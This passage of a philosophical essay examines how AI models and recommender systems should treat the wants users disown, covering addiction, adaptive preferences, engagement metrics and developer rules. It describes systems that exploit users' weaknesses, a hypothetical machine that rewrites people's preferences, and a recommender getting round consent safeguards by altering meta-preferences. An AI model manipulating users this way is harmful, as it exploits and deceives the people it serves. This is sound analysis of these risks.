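Two German gamblers in *We are not the ones to blame* first favoured one-year bans, because more people would accept them, and then argued for unlimited ones. One of them, Carl, also wanted some way to reverse an unlimited ban. Danish law has a version of this seemingly contradictory arrangement. A bill from the 1990s in Folketingstidende lets a drug user cancel a detention contract at any time, except in connection with a detention that has already begun.

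Martin's assistant could follow the same principle. When he withdraws Monday's request on Friday evening, it records what he said but still holds the message until morning. If he says the same thing on a day when he hasn't seen or heard from his friend, it starts counting heroin as something he wants. Frankfurt's willing addict would readily say the same thing again on Tuesday, so he would wait a few days at most. If Martin said it only because of a craving, he probably won't repeat it.

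This still involves a judgement about which of his days to trust, because it favours the days without cues. It also fails for someone who craves heroin every waking hour and has no such days. The assistant would need an exception for emergencies, because the friend might be writing to say that he has overdosed. Still, a mistake usually means a message arrives twelve hours late, compared with two weeks in an institution under the Danish act. Several people in the Dutch interviews worried about directives that no longer matched what the patient wanted, so Martin's request could also lapse every few months unless he renewed it.

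### Requests that seem wrong to honour

Martin's Monday request is easy to sympathise with. These three, from invented people, are harder:

- Daniel grew up in a church that taught him to be ashamed of being attracted to men. He asks his assistant to treat the attraction as an addiction and to hide messages from men he might like.
- Ines has anorexia and regards it as the best part of her character. She asks her assistant to count her wish to be thinner and to treat her hunger as a weakness.
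- Robert, a landlord, feels sorry for tenants who fall behind with the rent. He asks his assistant to treat this compassion as a bias and to draft eviction notices without mentioning anyone's circumstances.

One argument for honouring all three requests is that the alternative lets other people decide what Daniel, Ines and Robert really want. History partly supports this argument, since American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a machine that deferred to experts about welfare would have told a contented gay man that he was ill. But a machine that did whatever it was told would now help Daniel act on the same mistaken belief that homosexuality is an illness.

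A second position is to honour such requests only if they survive informed reflection without pressure, which is a form of idealised preference. This works fairly well for Daniel. He could meet gay men outside his church, live for a while away from people who shame him, and then decide. If he still wanted to be celibate, as some religious people do, his request would deserve more weight. Ines's case is much harder, because she may know every medical fact, be calm and have held the same view for years. She passes most of the tests that Martin's Monday self passes. To exclude her request, we would have to add that the reflection must be free of the illness, which already assumes that her wish to be thinner is a symptom. A self-binding directive can't help if she fell ill at 13 and has never been a healthy adult who could sign one.

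The third position relies on an account of welfare that doesn't depend on what the person thinks. Starvation is bad for Ines whether or not she agrees. This position gives the most plausible answer in her case, but people need a reason to trust the account of welfare behind it, and Daniel's pastor also has such an account. It seems safest to rely on one where the harm is severe and hard to reverse, and where people with very different ideas of a good life agree that it is a harm. Death by starvation meets that standard, but living without a partner doesn't.

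Robert's request mainly affects other people. He might still endorse it after any amount of reflection, and ignoring his compassion might make him richer. But his tenants' interests matter whether or not he feels sorry for them, so the assistant can leave his compassion out of its model of him and still refuse to help with an unfair eviction. That refusal is one of Goodin's output filters. Treating compassion as a bias is not always wrong. A donor might ask her assistant to discount the pity she feels for one photographed child, so that her money saves more children she will never see.

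### Preferences that adapt to bad circumstances

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people form because better options seem closed to them. He illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his mind without choosing to or noticing, which Elster contrasts with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

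Daniel's request fits this description if he disowns his attraction because he can't imagine his family accepting it. Martin's withdrawal on Friday may fit it too. Someone who has failed to quit five times can make failure easier to bear by deciding that he never much wanted to stop. So Elster's idea is a reason to be suspicious of some endorsements as well as some disownings, but it doesn't determine which of Martin's two requests to trust.

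Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a violent husband and saw the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum thinks a just society can't take such acceptance as its guide. She instead lists capabilities that everyone should have, including health, bodily safety and emotional attachments. These are opportunities that people don't have to use, so a person with plenty of food is free to fast. On this view, the assistant could help Daniel to live as a celibate but shouldn't quietly close off his chances of living otherwise. The distinction is less helpful with Ines, who has food in the house, unless one argues that her illness has taken away her real opportunity to eat it.

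Serene Khader is more cautious about second-guessing people. Her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) examines preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that would probably change in better ones. She denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who gives her husband the best food may be making a sensible bargain for security in a household where he controls everything else. Khader therefore wants outsiders to find out what the preference does for the person, and to work with that person to improve the conditions.

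This suggests asking Daniel what would happen if the messages appeared. He may answer that his father reads his phone and would throw him out. In that case he has a good reason to want the messages hidden, and the assistant can hide them without recording his attraction as an addiction. It should tell him that it is hiding the messages but not recording an addiction, or he will wrongly believe that it has accepted his view of himself.

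### Removing a want instead of discounting it

If Martin could lose his craving altogether, the assistant wouldn't need to decide how to count it. If the assistant only discounts the craving, he still has to sit through it on Friday evening with a phone that won't help him satisfy it. Removing the craving would spare him that, and he would have no craving on Friday to make him object.

The last advantage is also the danger. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the world or by changing the preference. Changing the preference is sometimes kinder. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes people strongly desire whatever is already the case. Everyone's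 preferences would then be fully satisfied, but most people would find the result appalling.

Higher-order preferences don't prevent this by themselves. A person may have a second-order preference that nobody interfere with a first-order one, but Zinke replies that one can change the second-order preference first. A system could remove Martin's objection to being an addict, then remove his wish to quit, and then supply the heroin. Zinke quotes a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Parfit offers to improve someone's life by injecting them with an addictive drug. They will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for more, and he will give them as much as they need.

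Zinke allows one exception, for a preference that forbids interference with itself, since nobody can change it without violating it. Someone who only adds up satisfied preferences could still say that satisfying other preferences outweighs the violation.

To rule out the machine, Zinke considers a principle that one should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. Zinke doubts that preference satisfaction can justify this principle, because the reason for it seems to be respect for people's autonomy. The principle also doesn't settle Martin's case. He can't both take heroin and abstain, so it permits changing one of these wants but doesn't determine which one should be changed. The assistant can decide this from his request on Monday, provided that it has good reason to trust that request.

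Discounting the craving has the advantage that Martin can reverse it. If Friday's complaint about shame turns out to be right, the assistant can start counting the craving again next week, but it couldn't restore a want that was gone. So it makes sense to discount a want while the person is still undecided about it, and to help him lose it once he has asked for this consistently and knows what the treatment involves. Martin should also get that treatment openly from his clinic, not through months of small nudges from an assistant that could satisfy him more easily without the craving.

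Removal isn't a real option for Daniel. An American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2009 that efforts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to work and carried some risk of harm. Robert might be able to harden himself against his tenants with practice, but he would probably feel less for his children too.

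## Recommender systems and AI assistants

Few if any assistants ask people how to interpret their cravings, but companies that run social media feeds already have to decide what counts as a want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Designers who rank posts this way assume that people want whatever holds their attention. If Martin kept stopping at posts about heroin, such a feed would show him more of them.

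### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when a platform makes this assumption but wants to help its users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. In the second case, a kind host who refills the bowl makes things worse.

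In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self and looks at items one at a time:

- The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, the chance that it still wants more is *q*.
- Each item costs *W*, which is what the user would gain by doing something else.
- After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, and the user then carries on automatically. The reflective self can stop only when the impulsive self isn't interested.

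Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it foresees what the impulsive self will do. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both lines, the part before the operator covers the items the reflective self wants, and the part after it covers the items the user views once the reflective self has had enough. If the value would be negative, the user stays away.

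If *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

If a platform measured only how many items a user consumed, the user would seem more and more satisfied until they suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net value. As long as the user still gains overall, the platform can make the content slightly more moreish and keep them there longer.

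Some moreishness can be good for people. If the more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that *v* is 3 + *p*, the user does best when *p* is about 0.55, which gives a value of 11.5. Engagement peaks when *p* is about 0.94, where the value has fallen back to zero.

Engagement can also mislead when nobody is acting on impulse. Suppose *p* is 0 and the platform switches to content with a *v* of 1.5 and a *q* of 0.9. The user now wants ten items but gains only 0.5 from each, so engagement doubles while the total value falls from 10 to 5. For example, someone may have to watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than something else on offer, it must either be more moreish or hold the user for longer with less value per item.

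A platform can't tell from viewing times alone which of these things is happening, so they suggest asking users. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A platform could also compare how long people want to stay with how long they do stay. It shouldn't simply minimise the difference, because a user who never visits can't stay longer than they want to.

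Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is also a normative assumption. It works for someone who scrolls past midnight and hates doing so, but it works less well for a man who feels guilty about watching comedy, the one part of his evening he loves, because he was brought up to think it a waste of time.

### Ranking by what users say they want

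Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

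The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm's choice compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

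Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so their behaviour suggests that they prefer it. When asked, users preferred the algorithm's choices only very slightly, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological list. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people want to read about politics, but it gives little support to the broader complaint that feeds mostly show people things they don't want.

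The researchers also simulated a feed based on the answers by giving each tweet 1 point for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then keeping each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side.

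Nobody used the simulated feed. It also had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of those. A real platform, with more to choose from, might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

A yes in this survey is a stated first-order preference. Someone can enjoy insults about his political opponents, ask for more of them and still wish he didn't enjoy them. Milli and colleagues asked people about the tweets, not about which preferences they wished they had, so their simulated feed would keep showing him the insults.

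### Changes that users welcome

Feeds also influence what people want. A system can predict its users better by learning about them or by making them more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, discuss several proposals for removing the incentive to change people. One would base recommendations on the preferences users would have had if they had never used the system. Another would penalise a system for causing "unnatural" changes, meaning those that random recommendations wouldn't have caused.

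Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some of these changes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe site gradually got him to like them, that would benefit him. Doing the same to somebody who was happy to dislike mushrooms might be manipulation. The two cases look the same if you consider only how the site caused the change. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system has to know users' meta-preferences.

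This is a convincing argument about telling good changes from bad ones. But a platform could prevent much manipulation without knowing anything about its users' meta-preferences, for example by listing posts in date order, though this would also prevent changes that people want, such as the mushroom hater's.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should ask for consent before showing people something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers. This requires a system that can predict its own effects. They also admit that a system could get round the safeguard by changing people's meta-preferences first, which is how Zinke's machine would win Martin's approval for his addiction.

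### The danger of knowing someone's weaknesses

A system that knows which of Martin's wants he disowns also knows where he is weak. Gorman and Armstrong built a model recommender to show why this is dangerous. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline, and five describe which tricks work on them, such as cliffhangers. Every video has ten matching numbers, and

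chance of watching to the end = exp(−(distance from tastes)² − (distance from weaknesses)²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100 × (distance from tastes)²

A benefit of 0 means the user would have been just as well off doing something else. The tricks affect whether people watch but bring them no benefit.

Suppose a documentary has a squared distance of 0.05 from the user's tastes and 0.5 from their weaknesses. The user has a 58% chance of finishing it and gains 5. A cliffhanger series has a squared distance of 0.15 from the user's tastes and 0.05 from their weaknesses. The user has an 82% chance of finishing an episode and loses 5. A system that is rewarded for completed videos will choose the series.

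Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users:

| System | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows tastes and weaknesses, wants videos watched | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Picks the video closest to the user's tastes | About 46% | About +3 |

Gorman and Armstrong also tested two systems designed to get people to watch videos, one that started with information only about people's tastes and one that started with information only about their weaknesses. The two were equally good at getting people to watch, but the one with information about tastes did less harm because it had to offer people something they liked, whereas the other could only exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and working out the values from behaviour.

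The result depends partly on the assumption that the tricks are worth nothing to the user. It also seems to show that a system's goal matters more than the information it starts with. Only the system with a different goal left users better off. The system that started with only users' tastes protected them for a while, but it learned their weaknesses from viewing records and became more harmful as it did.

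Everything Martin has asked for still requires the assistant to hold information that could be used against him. To treat his craving as a bias, the assistant has to know that his friend triggers the craving and that he usually buys within the hour. A dealer could use the same information to sell to him. Even a modelling preference reveals a weakness, and a database of the wants that millions of people disown would be very valuable to advertisers.

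Martin could follow Gorman and Armstrong's advice and tell the assistant only what he values, such as his sister being able to rely on him. That would help it plan his Friday evenings, but it might not recognise the friend's message as a threat to the plan. He could instead tell it to hold this friend's messages after noon, without saying why. The assistant would learn very little that anyone could exploit, but it would be no help if he met a new dealer.

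Engineers could also keep information about his triggers separate from any system that could exploit it. The program that holds the information could run only on his phone, where it could delay messages but never choose what he sees or buys. Charging him the same subscription however long he uses the assistant would remove one motive for misuse. Neither measure fully protects him, because a company can change its software or business model after it has collected the data. But withholding the information wouldn't protect him much either, since feeds that maximise engagement already infer people's weaknesses from their behaviour.

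### What developers say about reliance

Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that most widely used AI systems depend on the assumption that satisfying people's preferences also serves their values. In their published rules, developers now ask assistants to do more than satisfy preferences.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should consider what users want right now, the goals behind their requests and their long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. The acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone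 relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, not because they feel compelled to.

This makes a higher-order preference the test of whether reliance is acceptable. Anthropic limits the idea by telling Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is ambiguous. Martin's requests are clear, but they conflict. Anthropic generally gives its own instructions the most weight, followed by those of businesses that build products on Claude and then those of users. That ranking can't settle his case, because his Monday and Friday requests come from the same user.

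The rules are clearer about the friend. Anthropic says Claude should treat instructions inside an email or document as information, not as orders. If an agent built on Claude handled Martin's messages and the friend wrote "tell him to bring cash", the agent wouldn't have to pass that on as a task.

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's models should aim to benefit the user, and not to raise revenue or keep people on the site when that does them no good. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should help people make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should relate to teenagers.

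OpenAI also trains its models to discourage "emotional reliance". According to Search Engine Journal, the company uses this term for signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from real people or interfere with daily life. This standard is based on harm, so it can apply to users who are happy with their attachment. For example, a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and has stopped seeing his friends might say, after thinking it over, that he prefers it this way. His reliance would pass a test of endorsement but would probably count as emotional reliance. Anthropic's rules could be read as accepting or discouraging it, because they refer to the person's genuine interest as well as to endorsement.

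Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI reported that an update in October 2025 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, based on its own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. That figure measures how well a model follows the company's view of healthy use, but not whether it would treat users' wants as the users had asked.

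There appears to be no published test of this, though one could be fairly simple. Researchers could give an assistant Martin's log and his Monday request, then send it a week of messages. They would check whether it still predicted that he would be at risk on Friday, whether it left heroin off its list of what he enjoys, and whether it kept delivering harmless messages from his friend. They could then have Martin withdraw the request on Friday and see what the assistant did.

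### Profiles and the law

People can correct a system's model of them only if they can see it. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems show people the preferences inferred about them. If a system infers that someone likes musicals from the 1970s, the person could confirm this or say that those viewings were a one-off, in which case the system would treat them as an anomaly.

Some companies now offer part of this. In December 2025, Instagram introduced an editable list of the topics it infers a user wants to see in short videos. ChatGPT lets people read and delete the memories it has saved about them. These controls are useful but blunt. If Martin deleted a memory that he uses heroin, he would be as unprotected as if he had deleted the purchases from his log. He could instead add a sentence about how to interpret the memory, but the language models that Ashkinaze and colleagues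 tested were poor at acting on such instructions.

European data protection law gives people some rights over these profiles. The General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics, including their preferences, interests and behaviour. People can ask for a copy of the data that a company holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected and, in many cases, object to profiling. The right to correction works well for a wrong date of birth, but it is much less clear how it applies to an entry like "likes heroin". Martin would call the entry inaccurate, and the company could point to six years of purchases. If Steiner is right that no fact settles what Martin wants, the right to correction can't resolve this disagreement.

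The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make this choice permanently on Facebook and Instagram, because the apps kept switching them back. But an unprofiled feed ignores the wants that people endorse as well as those they disown. If a gambler who is trying to stop uses it to avoid betting videos, he also loses his personalised cookery videos.

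Regulators have also begun to act against addictive design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Regulating such features protects people without anyone having to learn their preferences or weaknesses. On Kleinberg and colleagues' account, however, a feature's effect depends on the content. Automatically refilling a bowl matters a great deal if it holds chips but very little if it holds salad. Autoplay may likewise be harmful in some feeds and merely convenient in others.

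### Limits on how far a system may change someone

*Constructive Alignment*, the workshop paper that proposed limits on inner conflict and later regret, also proposes a limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran compare how a person's preferences would develop with an AI system and how they would develop under some baseline, such as no intervention. They then restrict both the speed and the total size of the difference:

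difference at any time ≤ a maximum step

sum of the differences over time ≤ an agreed budget

They add that a system shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and that when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. They also separate what the system does from how designers make it present information and choices, so that researchers can trace a change in someone to one or the other. They argue that the requirements should be stricter the more a system can influence people.

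A limit of this kind would rule out the recommender that slowly turns a casual gambler into a compulsive one, but it can also rule out help. Suppose we measure the strength of Martin's craving from 0 to 1, and that without the assistant it would stay at 0.8 all year. If the assistant helped him bring it down to 0.3, the difference would be 0.5. A strict limit would forbid this but allow an assistant that left his craving unchanged.

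Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where someone's existing path already includes serious harm, such as addiction. Designers then have to choose another baseline, which means deciding which changes are improvements. For Martin, the baseline could be the course of treatment he signed up for at the clinic. The limit would then let the assistant help him as far as that treatment was meant to take him, but not push him much further.
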